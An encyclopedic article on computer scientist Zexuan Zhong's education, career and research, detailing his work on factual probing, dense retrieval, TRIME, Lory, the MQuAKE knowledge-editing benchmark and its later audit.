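# Zexuan Zhong: education, research and career

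## Education, doctorate and employment

Zexuan Zhong is a computer scientist who works on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He received his doctorate from Princeton University in 2024, advised by Danqi Chen, then joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and had moved to Meta by September 2026. Much of his research concerns how language models store facts, how they can look facts up in an outside collection of text, and what happens when someone changes a fact. His best-known papers include MQuAKE, which tests whether changing a fact also changes a model's answers to related questions, and a study of how an attacker can plant passages in the text collections that such systems search.

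### Basic concepts

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually the next word. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, and an ordinary model keeps everything it has learned in them. Luke Zettlemoyer's lecture slides *Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, adapted from a 2023 tutorial by Akari Asai, Sewon Min, Zhong and Chen, give the example of a model trained on text that includes the sentence "The capital city of Ontario is Toronto". The model later receives the sentence without its last word and has to complete it. Training has adjusted many parameters to make "Toronto" the likely next word, without storing the answer as a separate entry.

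In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) named three problems with keeping facts this way: the models produce fluent falsehoods (hallucinations), they adapt poorly to kinds of text unlike their training data, and readers have no good way to verify what they produce. They advocated retrieval augmentation, which lets the model search an external collection of text, called a datastore, and use what it finds. For each query, a component called the retriever picks out the most relevant passages, often by comparing vectors (lists of numbers that represent the content of a text), and the model draws on those passages as it answers. A datastore holds raw text rather than labelled examples, and Zettlemoyer puts its size at billions to trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Its owner can add or delete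 a document without training anything.

Facts also go out of date. For example, a country may get a new prime minister after a model's training has ended. Retraining a large model to correct one name would be very expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing methods, which change particular facts that a trained model gives while leaving the rest alone. Some of these methods rewrite part of the weights. Others leave the weights unchanged and retrieve the correction from an outside store.

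### Peking University and Illinois

Zhong earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Peking University in 2017 and a master's at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2019, according to his speaker biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. According to his home page, he interned at Microsoft Research Asia, mentored by Zaiqing Nie, from July 2016 to May 2017, worked as a research assistant to Tao Xie at Illinois from September 2017 to May 2019, and spent May to August 2018 as a visiting research assistant with Fadel Adib at the MIT Media Lab.

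The online bibliography *Zexuan Zhong* lists 2018 papers by him on linking user identities and on defending neural networks against adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a network make mistakes), as well as a workshop paper on judging food quality and safety using wireless stickers.

The project closest to his later work is *SemRegex* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a program that turns plain English into regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Two regular expressions can look different but match exactly the same strings. The usual method trained a model to reproduce the one pattern in the training set and penalised it for an equally correct alternative. SemRegex instead gave the model a reward of 1 when its pattern meant the same as the reference and 0 when it did not. It checked this by converting both patterns into minimal deterministic finite automata,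 state machines that come out identical whenever two patterns are equivalent. For languages such as Python, where no such perfect check may be available, the team proposed running test cases instead, and also tried that approach on regular expressions.

With the exact check, SemRegex beat the previous best system on all three datasets. The largest gain, 12.6 percentage points, came on the smallest dataset, KB13. A quarter of KB13's 824 examples are set aside for testing, so the gain amounts to roughly 26 more correct patterns. The other two datasets have 10,000 examples each, so the smaller gains there, 2.9 and 4.1 points, are probably a better guide to the improvement.

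### Princeton

Zhong's home page, which is out of date, describes him as a fifth-year doctoral student at Princeton. Together with his master's degree, this suggests that he started the doctorate in 2019. He also notes that a J.P. Morgan PhD fellowship paid for part of his research. Northwestern University's *Doctoral Student Chenkai Weng Receives J.P. Morgan AI Research Fellowship* describes that programme as support for thesis work, open only to students whom their universities nominate by invitation. The year of Zhong's award is not on record.

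In their first paper together, *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction* (2020), Zhong and Chen trained two separate models for information extraction, the task of pulling structured facts out of text. The first model labels the entities in a sentence, such as people, organisations and scientific methods. The second decides how each pair of entities is related. It rereads the sentence for every pair, with markers around the two entities to show which is the subject, which is the object, and what type each has. Most systems at the time did both tasks in one joint model, on the accepted theory that the tasks inform each other and that a mistake in the first would otherwise spoil the second.

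On three standard benchmarks, this simple pipeline beat earlier joint models that used the same pre-trained encoders by 1.7 to 2.8 points of F1, a score that balances missed relations against false ones. Further tests suggested that it did better because the two tasks need different information from the sentence, and making them share it hurt performance. Reading the sentence again for each pair is slow, so Zhong and Chen added a batched approximation that ran 8 to 16 times faster but lowered F1 by about one point on one of the benchmarks. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021, and the system is called PURE.

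In 2022 he worked with Mengzhou Xia, another of Chen's students, on making models smaller. The two main methods were pruning, which deletes parts of a trained model, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Pruned models had rarely run more than two or three times faster than the original, while distilled ones ran much faster but needed a long round of training on unlabelled text. Xia, Zhong and Chen (2022), in *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models*, presented CoFi, a method that prunes at several scales at once, removing whole layers, individual attention heads within layers, and single dimensions. They applied it to BERT, a widely used Google model, and cut it from 85 million parameters to about 4.4 million, not counting the table of word vectors.

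The result ran about twelve times faster, and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.6%. TinyBERT, a distilled model of similar size and speed, scored 78.8%. CoFi took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor, where the first stage of TinyBERT's training alone took three and a half days on four. Xia and colleagues summed up the method as keeping more than 90% of the original accuracy at this level of compression, which holds for most of their tests but not for CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. There the score dropped from 61.2 to 35.6. (TinyBERT did worse still, at 32.5.)

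Alexander Wettig and Tianyu Gao led another study that started from BERT, *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022), with Zhong and Chen as co-authors. BERT is a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. Its designers hid 15% of the words, and nearly everyone after them used the same figure. The team trained models of three sizes and found that the best rate rose with size: about 15% for 51 million parameters, 20% for 124 million and 40% for 354 million. Even with 80% of the words hidden, which leaves text a person could hardly understand, the largest model kept about 95% of its performance on later tasks.

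Wettig and colleagues explained the pattern by separating two effects of a higher masking rate. Hiding more words makes each guess harder, which hurts, but it also gives the model more guesses to learn from, which helps. The advantage of 40% over 15% was modest, between 0.3 and 1.8 points on the first three tasks presented in the paper, and it depended on a short training schedule. When they trained for more than four times as many steps, the two rates performed about equally well. The study is therefore good evidence against always using 15%, but weaker evidence for using 40% instead.

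From June to December 2023, Zhong was a research intern at Meta, mentored by Mike Lewis. Lewis also co-authored the paper on Lory, a 2024 language model from Zhong's research on conditional computation, which uses only part of a model's parameters for each input so that the model can grow without a matching rise in computation.

### Collaborators

Chen is by far his most frequent co-author. The *Zexuan Zhong* page on NLPExplorer, an index of papers from the main language-processing conferences, lists twelve of his papers, and Chen co-wrote ten of them. The exceptions are SemRegex, which predates his time at Princeton, and a 2024 paper on using retrieval to speed up text generation.

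Zhong wrote two papers with Wettig, one on masking and one on planting hostile passages in searchable collections. Wettig finished his doctorate in 2026 and now works at Cursor. Xia, who worked with Zhong on pruning, also co-authored Lory. Zhong did privacy research with Yangsibo Huang, Samyak Gupta and the Princeton professor Kai Li. He worked with Asai on the 2023 tutorial and the 2024 paper arguing for retrieval.

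In 2023, Zhong and Chen wrote MQuAKE with three Stanford researchers, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts. Neither the conference index nor Chen's publication list at Princeton University shows another paper by Zhong with any of them.

### The defence, xAI and Meta

Zhong's public defence, which Princeton calls a "final public oral" (FPO), was set for 4 p.m. on Thursday, 21 November 2024, in the university's engineering building (Princeton University, *Zexuan Zhong will present his FPO*, 2024). The examiners were Chen, Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton and Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington. Kai Li and Sanjeev Arora served as readers. Besides Chen, Li had published with Zhong on privacy, and Zettlemoyer on the case for retrieval. The dissertation, *Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation and Conditional Computation*, brings together his work on retrieval, knowledge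 editing and Lory.

Chen's lab page is essentially the only source for Zhong's career after his doctorate. A copy from September 2026 lists him among her former students, with a doctorate in 2024, xAI as his first job and "Meta TBD" as his current position. An adviser's list of alumni is good evidence of where someone works, but Chen gives no dates, job titles or duties for either job. No reliable public source supplies these details or credits Zhong with work on a particular xAI or Meta model.

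xAI makes the Grok chatbot. By early 2026 it was also building coding tools and software agents to compete with products from OpenAI and Anthropic, as described in Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). TBD Lab is the unit of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, that develops its large language models; Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, leads it. According to Matthew Urwin, in *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Meta created the division in June 2025 and split it into TBD Lab and three other teams that August. Zhong's move there therefore falls somewhere between the summer of 2025 and September 2026. Two other researchers from Chen's group, Gao and the former postdoctoral researcher Yong Lin, are at the same lab.

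He published less from about the time he left Princeton. The bibliography *Zexuan Zhong* lists 24 papers from 2018 to 2024, counting the entity paper twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper. Chen's list adds a 2026 conference paper on defending retrieval systems against corrupted passages, but it was already available as a preprint in 2024.

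## Research on how language models store and look up facts

### The dissertation

In his dissertation, Zhong looks for alternatives to the usual way of improving language models, which is to give them more parameters and more text. According to its abstract, which Princeton University published with the notice of his defence, scaling up in this way sharply raises computing costs, and models that keep everything in their parameters adapt badly to unfamiliar kinds of text, are hard to correct, lose rare facts and can leak private data from their training text.

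The dissertation offers two remedies, retrieval augmentation and conditional computation. The first covers TRIME, a way of training a model to use a datastore, and MQuAKE, the test of knowledge editing, while the second covers Lory. The abstract reports results on efficiency, new domains and knowledge editing, but none on rare facts or private data.

Zhong had already studied the underlying problem in two 2021 papers. One is about how to get facts out of a model's parameters, and the other is about how well search systems find facts in outside text.

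### Drawing facts out of a model's parameters

Researchers can test which facts a language model holds by giving it a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checking whether it supplies "Florence". The LAMA benchmark, which Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019, contains 34,039 such facts from the public database Wikidata, covering 41 relations such as place of birth. With hand-written sentences, BERT got 31.1% of them right. Petroni's team treated such scores as a lower bound, because a model might hold a fact but fail to supply it when the sentence is poorly worded.

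Other researchers then used a separate set of facts to search for better wording. The best of these methods, AutoPrompt, reached 42.2%, often with strings of words that make no sense to a person. A model converts each word into a vector before processing it. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced OptiPrompt, which adjusts these vectors directly instead of searching for words. For each relation, it can start from the vectors of the hand-written sentence, then change them step by step to make the right answers more likely on 800 example facts. BERT's parameters stay fixed. OptiPrompt raised the score to 48.6%.

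The 48.6% score may overstate how many of the facts BERT holds, because the prompts might have learned some answers from the examples. None of the example facts appear in the test, but the two sets share patterns. For instance, 72% of the answers about continents are "Antarctica". A simple word-counting classifier with no access to BERT got 24.6% of the test right. On questions about manufacturers it got 62%, since it could learn that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

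To measure the problem, the team ran OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's design but random parameters, so it held no facts. OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced correct answers, mostly by getting the network to give the most common answer every time. The team also trained networks with randomised parameters or word vectors on the training examples, to estimate how many test facts could be guessed from those examples. They labelled a fact "easy" if one of these networks or the word-counting classifier predicted it, and "hard" otherwise.

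| Prompts | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt scored 34.1 points higher than hand-written prompts on the easy facts and 8.7 points higher on the hard ones. Much of its advantage therefore probably comes from the training examples, but it also seems to bring out facts that other prompts miss. Even the hard score is not a clean measure of the facts BERT stores, because the training examples may contain patterns that the controls failed to detect.

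Later studies have found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models store more facts than even the best single prompt reveals, and that training them to follow instructions makes recall worse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it in at least one context, but as known only if the model answers correctly across different phrasings and in both directions. It identifies recall as the main bottleneck. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models by default recall facts less well than they could, and that reinforcement learning improves their recall. Training may therefore correct some of the errors that retrieval is meant to fix.

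### Which questions vector search misses

Retrieval only helps if the retriever finds the right passage. Keyword search, such as the standard method BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question. Dense retrievers compare vectors, so they can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the question. By 2021, dense retrievers were well ahead of keyword search on popular tests. On one of them, Natural Questions, the dense retriever DPR had a passage with the answer in its top 20 results 80.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for BM25.

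In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found the opposite result on much simpler questions. They built a collection called EntityQuestions by turning 24 kinds of Wikidata fact into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" On these, DPR scored 49.7% and BM25 scored 72.0%. On questions asking who someone's child was, DPR scored 19.2% and BM25 scored 85.0%. Training DPR on four sets of questions instead of one raised its average only to 56.7%.

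DPR did well on questions about famous people and places, but its accuracy fell quickly as they became more obscure. Fame affected BM25 much less. Training DPR on birthplace questions about other people largely closed the gap on that type of question, raising its score from 25.4% to 73.9%, compared with BM25's 75.3%. Updating only the part of DPR that converts passages into vectors gave almost the same result (72.8%), but updating only the part that converts questions gave 45.4%, which suggests that the passage vectors were the main problem. Before the extra training, the vectors for passages about different people's birthplaces were close together, which made it hard to pick out the right person.

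The team tried two fixes. Training on one type of question raised the EntityQuestions average by a few points but hurt performance elsewhere. After training on birthplace questions, for example, DPR's score on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%. In the more promising approach, the team built the passage vectors with a model trained on much more varied questions, then trained a separate question converter for each relation. This reached 68.4%, still below BM25, and it requires knowing the types of question in advance.

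EntityQuestions suits keyword search, since every question contains the name to match. But people often ask questions like these, and a retriever that fails on obscure names is weakest on the rare facts that models also store poorly in their parameters. In *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) later used the entities in a question to choose the documents. Their method answered questions more accurately and more efficiently than the dense and keyword methods they tested.

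### TRIME: training with a memory

An earlier system, kNN-LM, added a datastore to a language model after training. It went through a large text and stored a vector for the context at each position, together with the word that came next. To predict a word, it found stored contexts similar to the current one and raised the probability of the words that had followed them. But the model's training had not prepared it for this kind of lookup. Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022), in *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*, presented TRIME, which includes a memory in the training itself. It gives each candidate word w, after a context c, the probability

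P(w | c) ∝ exp(e(w) · f(c)) + Σ exp(sim(g(c), g(cⱼ)))

The first term, which an ordinary model also uses, compares the model's vector for the context, f(c), with a learned vector for the word, e(w). The sum covers every context cⱼ in the memory whose next word was w, and adds more for contexts that resemble the current one. The function g produces the vectors for this comparison, and sim is their dot product divided by the square root of their dimension. The sign ∝ means the model then scales the results so the probabilities of all words add up to 1. Training minimises −log P for the word that came next.

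Suppose the context is "The capital city of Ontario is", and the first term is 2 for "Toronto", 3 for "Ottawa" and 5 for all other words together (these numbers are invented). An ordinary model would wrongly give Ottawa a higher probability (3/10, or 30%) than Toronto (2/10, or 20%). Now suppose the memory holds two contexts. "Ontario's parliament meets in", followed by "Toronto", is very similar to the current context and adds 8 to Toronto's total. "The capital of Canada is", followed by "Ottawa", adds 2 to Ottawa's. Toronto's probability rises to 10/20, or 50%, and Ottawa's falls to 5/20, or 25%. Training on the correct answer, "Toronto", would also move the two Ontario contexts closer together and the Canadian one further away.

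The difficulty is that the full memory can hold around 100 million contexts, and their vectors change whenever training changes the model. Recomputing them all at each step would be far too expensive. TRIME therefore uses the other text in the same training batch, whose vectors the model has to compute anyway. The choice of text for the batch depends on the memory that the finished model will use:

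- For recent words, the memory is simply the earlier part of the same passage.
- For long documents, the batch contains consecutive passages from one document.
- For a large external datastore, the batch contains passages from different documents that share many words, which BM25 selects. The model tended to rely on the nearby words and ignore the other passages, so the team hid the nearby words from the memory 90% of the time.

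The main test used a model with 247 million parameters and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.70 | 3,600 |
| TRIME, recent words only | 17.76 | 3,600 |
| kNN-LM, with a cache of recent text | 16.23 | 300 |
| TRIME, external datastore | 15.41 | 300 |
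| TRIME, external datastore, exact distances | 15.37 | 50 |

The version of TRIME that uses only recent words improves on the ordinary model without slowing it down. Adding an external datastore helps much more but makes the model 12 times slower. About three-quarters of the improvement from 18.70 to 15.41 comes from having a datastore, since kNN-LM achieves that much without special training. The rest comes from TRIME's training. According to the dissertation abstract, TRIME gets better results at the same computational budget, which fits the version without a datastore but not the slower version that improves most.

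TRIME also did well on unfamiliar text. An ordinary model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 53.98 on a collection of books. TRIME, given a datastore of book text but no further training, reached 27.84, compared with 32.87 for kNN-LM. This strongly supports the dissertation's claim about new domains, but only for small models, since the largest model the team could test had 247 million parameters.

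### Lory: merging experts

Conditional computation is a different way to reduce the computation a model needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router usually picks one or a few of them for each token. This makes training difficult because training works by making small adjustments and measuring their effect, while the choice of expert is all-or-nothing.

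An earlier method, SMEAR, blended the experts instead of choosing among them. The merged expert has the parameters Σ eᵢθᵢ, where eᵢ is the router's weight for expert i and θᵢ is that expert's parameters. This lets the router's weights change smoothly during training. But building a new merged expert for every token would take far too much computation, and SMEAR had worked only on classifying whole texts.

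In *Lory*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2024) made the method practical for language models by merging experts once per segment. Lory splits 4,096 tokens of training text into 16 segments of 256. It averages the model's internal vectors over one segment, feeds the average to the router, and uses the resulting merged expert for the next segment. Using the current segment's average would give the model information about the words it has to predict. When the trained model generates text, it merges the experts once, based on the prompt, and uses the result for the whole answer.

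Training text usually joins unrelated documents, so one segment may not help much in predicting the next. Lory therefore places similar documents next to each other. This greatly increased its advantage over an ordinary model, and individual experts came to specialise in particular kinds of text, such as scientific papers.

The team trained models on 150 billion tokens with 8, 16 or 32 experts. The merged models had 0.3 or 1.5 billion active parameters, and the largest versions had 6.8 and 29.5 billion in total. With 32 experts, the smaller model had a perplexity of 15.5 on books, compared with 18.0 for an ordinary (dense) model of the same active size. This is the 13.9% gain highlighted in the paper's abstract. The larger model's perplexity was 12.3, compared with 13.6 for its dense equivalent, a gain of about 10%.

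On 17 other tasks, the larger model's average score rose from 51.9 to 56.5, but about 85% of that gain came from two tests that involve judging whether Amazon and Yelp reviews are positive. The extra 28 billion parameters made little difference on factual questions. The score rose from 23.8 to 25.4 on TriviaQA and fell from 7.6 to 7.0 on Natural Questions. Lory's results are therefore stronger evidence that it makes language modelling more efficient than that it improves the storage of facts.

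Lory had lower perplexity on books and Python code than Expert Choice, a leading method that routes each token separately, but higher perplexity on general web text. Lory also needs access to every expert's parameters, which could become a bottleneck in models above 100 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts has since become the standard design for leading models, but the 2026 DeepSeek models discussed below still pick separate experts for each token.

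### The case for replacing ordinary models

The 2023 tutorial on retrieval took place at ACL, a major language-processing conference. The following year, Asai and colleagues argued that retrieval-augmented models should replace purely parametric ones as the next generation of language models. They pointed out that parametric models, besides producing falsehoods and being hard to adapt and verify, had become too large for many institutions to run, and that it is hard to remove private or copyrighted text from a model once it is trained. Removing such text from a datastore is simple, and smaller models could do more if they did not have to memorise everything.

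They conceded three obstacles:

- Retrievers look for text that resembles the question, which often does not help with reasoning.
- Most systems simply paste the retrieved text into the prompt of a model that was trained without retrieval, so irrelevant passages can easily mislead it.
- Searching very large datastores takes a great deal of hardware, and good shared software was lacking.

They also acknowledged that retrieval might not eliminate hallucinations.

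Later work has weakened the first and third obstacles. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a datastore of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, textbooks, papers and mathematics. It raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a hard test across 14 disciplines, and from 46.9% to 55.9% on competition mathematics. The variety of sources mattered, since with the same basic search the model scored 43.0% on MMLU Pro using Wikipedia alone and 47.7% using the full collection. The system answered searches in under a second on one machine with 456 gigabytes of memory, whereas an earlier web-scale datastore needed more than 12 terabytes.

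Other researchers have addressed the second obstacle by changing how models learn. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) gave a model an external database of facts during training and did not train it to predict the values it could look up there. The model learned to search for these facts instead of memorising them, and it performed competitively with much larger models. *Co-LMLM* (2026) extends this approach by letting the model learn how to represent its queries. Storing facts externally is useful because a model's capacity is limited. *KARLA* (2026) cites estimates that a model can store only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or roughly 250 megabytes for a billion parameters.

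DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took a different approach with Engram, a system that keeps the lookup inside the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how Engram uses the last two or three tokens to find entries in a huge table of learned vectors, then reduces the influence of any entries that do not fit the context. The model can therefore look up a phrase such as "Alexander the Great" instead of piecing the name together over several layers.

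The team took a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters and replaced some of its experts with a table of equal size. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 57.4 to 60.4, and its score on BBH, a reasoning test, rose from 50.9 to 55.9. When they switched the table off, the model kept only 29% of its performance on TriviaQA but 81–93% on reading comprehension, so the table holds much of the model's factual knowledge. Even a table of 100 billion parameters slowed generation by less than 3%.

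Engram supports the idea that models should look facts up instead of computing them, but it lacks most of what Asai and colleagues wanted from a datastore. Its table holds learned vectors, not documents, so readers cannot check sources in it and owners cannot simply delete them. Engram also raised the score on PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, only from 19.2 to 19.4.

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether retrieval can replace training. The team trained models from 30 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of text, then gave them datastores of different sizes. Retrieval helped, but a datastore with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain. For the larger models, a datastore of text from their training data gave 72–92% of the benefit of new text. Much of the benefit therefore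 came from easier access to information already in the training data, which fits the evidence that recall is a bottleneck.

Singh and colleagues concluded that retrieval complements training but does not uniformly replace it. They used small models and one simple retriever, so retrieval might do more in a better system. But the evidence so far favours combining the two over the full replacement that Zhong and his co-authors proposed in 2024.

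## MQuAKE: testing whether an edited fact changes related answers

Before 2023, researchers usually judged a knowledge edit by asking the model for the new fact in several wordings and checking that unrelated facts had stayed the same. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) tests whether answers that depend on the edited fact change too. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the model should also give a new answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Zhong and Wu were equal first authors.

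### Edits and chains of facts

The paper represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. An edit, (s, r, o → o*), keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, as in (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). A multi-hop question is based on a chain of facts in which each fact's object is the next fact's subject. The question names only the first subject, and the answer is the last object.

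One of the paper's examples asks, "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" It takes three facts to answer, and the test changes two of them:

| Fact needed | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Creator's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

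The middle fact, that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, is true and was not edited. The model has to use it in place of what it learned about Stanton and Pixar.

### How the team built and scored the test

The team drew chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, using 37 common relations and the 20% of entities with the most links on Wikipedia. They discarded any chain containing a fact that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could not recall. ChatGPT then wrote three versions of each chain's question. To create edits, the team replaced one or more objects in each chain at random with others of a suitable kind, and kept the case only if the final answer changed. This produced 9,218 counterfactual cases, known as MQuAKE-CF.

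A second set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata. Most differences between the versions were only changes in how the database classified things, so the team kept six relations, such as head of government, where a difference probably reflected a real event. Each case has one edit.

The main score, multi-hop accuracy, counts a case as correct if the model answers at least one of the three phrasings correctly, so a score of 7% means that the model answered between 2.3% and 7% of the individual questions correctly. The team also measured how many edited facts the model could recall when asked directly.

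### What happened to edited models

The team tested four methods that change a model's weights:

- **Fine-tuning** trains one layer of the model on the new facts.
- **MEND** uses a second network, trained in advance, to turn each new fact into a change in the weights.
- **ROME** finds a layer that seems to hold the fact and rewrites part of it.
- **MEMIT** extends ROME to several layers, so that it can insert many facts at once.

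To limit computation, they used 3,000 of the counterfactual cases. They replaced this sample in September 2024 after an audit found errors in it. The scores below come from the corrected version unless marked otherwise.

When the team edited one case at a time, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the facts that MEMIT had inserted, but its multi-hop accuracy fell from 40.5% to 7.0%. In the 2023 version, it recalled 90.8% of the facts inserted with ROME, but its multi-hop accuracy fell from 43.4% to 7.6%. Even before editing, GPT-J failed on more than half of the multi-hop cases, although it could recall every fact in the chains.

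The team also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out the intermediate facts before it answers. This raised ROME's score to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%, while the unedited model scored 39.5%. ROME's average hides a large difference between short and long chains:

| Chain-of-thought accuracy, GPT-J | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.5% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
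| After ROME | 37.3% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

On the real changes in MQuAKE-T (2023 version), ROME and MEMIT both recalled every edit but answered only 0.3% of multi-hop questions correctly. Chain-of-thought prompting raised ROME's score to 11.3% and MEMIT's to 4.8%. MEND did much better with the same prompting, scoring 38.2% compared with 46.8% for the unedited model. This may be because MEND is good at editing particular relations, such as head of state.

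Zexuan Zhong and colleagues concluded that the editing methods hard-code new facts by changing weights locally, instead of integrating them into what the model knows. ROME's results on two-fact chains fit this conclusion, because the model did nearly as well as before once it could write down the edited fact and work from it. But the team inferred this from the models' answers and did not examine the networks themselves, which later researchers did.

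### MeLLo: keeping the edits outside the model

The paper's alternative, MeLLo, leaves the weights alone. It turns each edit into a sentence and stores the sentences in a searchable memory, which makes it a small case of the retrieval that Zhong advocated elsewhere. For the WALL-E question, the memory would contain "WALL-E was created by James Watt" and "The headquarters of University of Glasgow is located in the city of Beijing". MeLLo would then work as follows:

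1. The model writes a first subquestion, "Who created WALL-E?", and answers it from its own knowledge: Andrew Stanton.
2. A retriever finds the stored sentence closest to the subquestion, which is the one about Watt. The model judges that it contradicts "Andrew Stanton" and changes its answer to James Watt.
3. The model asks who employed James Watt and answers "University of Glasgow". The retriever again returns the closest sentence, although no edit covers this fact. The model has to recognise that the sentence does not contradict its answer, and keep the answer.
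4. The model asks where the University of Glasgow has its headquarters and answers "Glasgow". The retriever returns the sentence about Beijing, and the model changes its answer to Beijing, which is the final answer.

MeLLo needs no training and works with models whose weights are private. With one edited case in memory, it scored 38.9% with GPT-J, close to the unedited model's accuracy, and 52.1% with OpenAI's larger GPT-3.5. With the edits from all 3,000 cases in memory, the scores fell to 14.2% and 30.9%.

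Part of this fall comes from the retriever. With GPT-3.5, it found every edit a case needed 88.1% of the time when the memory held one case, but only 59.7% of the time when it held 3,000. But even with one case in memory, at least 36% of cases failed after the retriever had found all the right edits, so the model must often have made mistakes when splitting up the question or checking for contradictions.

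### Errors in the benchmark

MQuAKE became the standard test for multi-hop editing, and the only one in many papers. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) then audited it in *MQuAKE-Remastered*. The first author is Shaochen (Henry) Zhong of Rice University, not Zexuan Zhong.

The most serious error appears when researchers apply the edits from many cases at once. One case changes the official language of Helsinki from Finnish to Black Speech, a language invented by Tolkien. The expected answer to another case depends on the language still being Finnish, so a model that applies every edit correctly will get that case wrong. Such conflicts affect 998 of the 3,000 cases (33%) when all are edited together, and 14 when only 100 are edited.

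The auditors also found 672 cases in which all three phrasings leave out part of the chain. In one case, the question should be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three phrasings are about Mohler's own religion, so an edit to his employer should not change the answer.

The audit found errors in 67% of cases in the counterfactual sample and 76% in MQuAKE-T when researchers applied the edits from 100 cases and also tested the unedited cases. For instance, one edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, but the expected answer in an unedited case still places his country in Asia. The original protocol tested only edited cases, so these errors did not affect its published scores.

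Unedited cases are still worth testing because an editing method may apply edits to questions they should not affect. The auditors gave the example of a question about the capital of the country where the film *Premam* originated. The model correctly answered "India" at the first step. MeLLo then retrieved an irrelevant edit, "Carnatic music was created in the country of Poland", and looked for the capital of Poland.

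Shaochen Zhong and colleagues rewrote the questions and built a tool that hides conflicting edits from the memory while a method answers each question. The tool cannot work for methods that change the weights, so they also made a set of 6,334 cases that never conflict. To see how much the errors mattered, they ran their own method, GWalk, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with all 3,000 cases edited. It scored 39.6% on the original data and 71.5% on the repaired data. Removing the conflicts between edited cases accounted for nearly all of the difference.

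Zexuan Zhong and Wu confirmed the findings and released a new sample of 3,000 cases without conflicts between edits. Their corrected paper of September 2024 uses this sample. It still has 633 cases with incomplete questions and 17 duplicates. The main scores changed as follows:

| Score | 2023 version | September 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J, multi-hop | 43.4% | 40.5% |
| MEMIT, edits recalled | 97.4% | 96.2% |
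| MEMIT, multi-hop | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| ROME, multi-hop with chain-of-thought | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| MeLLo on GPT-J, 1 case | 20.3% | 38.9% |
| MeLLo on GPT-J, 3,000 cases | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| MeLLo on GPT-3.5, 1 case | 68.7% | 52.1% |
| MeLLo on GPT-3.5, 3,000 cases | 41.2% | 30.9% |

The finding about weight editing barely changed, as expected, because the team had edited one case at a time. MeLLo's scores changed much more. Conflicts between cases cannot explain the changes in its one-case scores, so something else in the sample or set-up probably changed too.

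### Why ROME edits fail in chains

An explanation of ROME's failures came from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. ROME treats part of a layer as a lookup table, in which a weight matrix W turns a vector k, representing the subject, into a vector v, representing what the model knows about it. To insert a fact, ROME works out the subject's vector k* and an output v* that would produce the new answer. It then replaces W with

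Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

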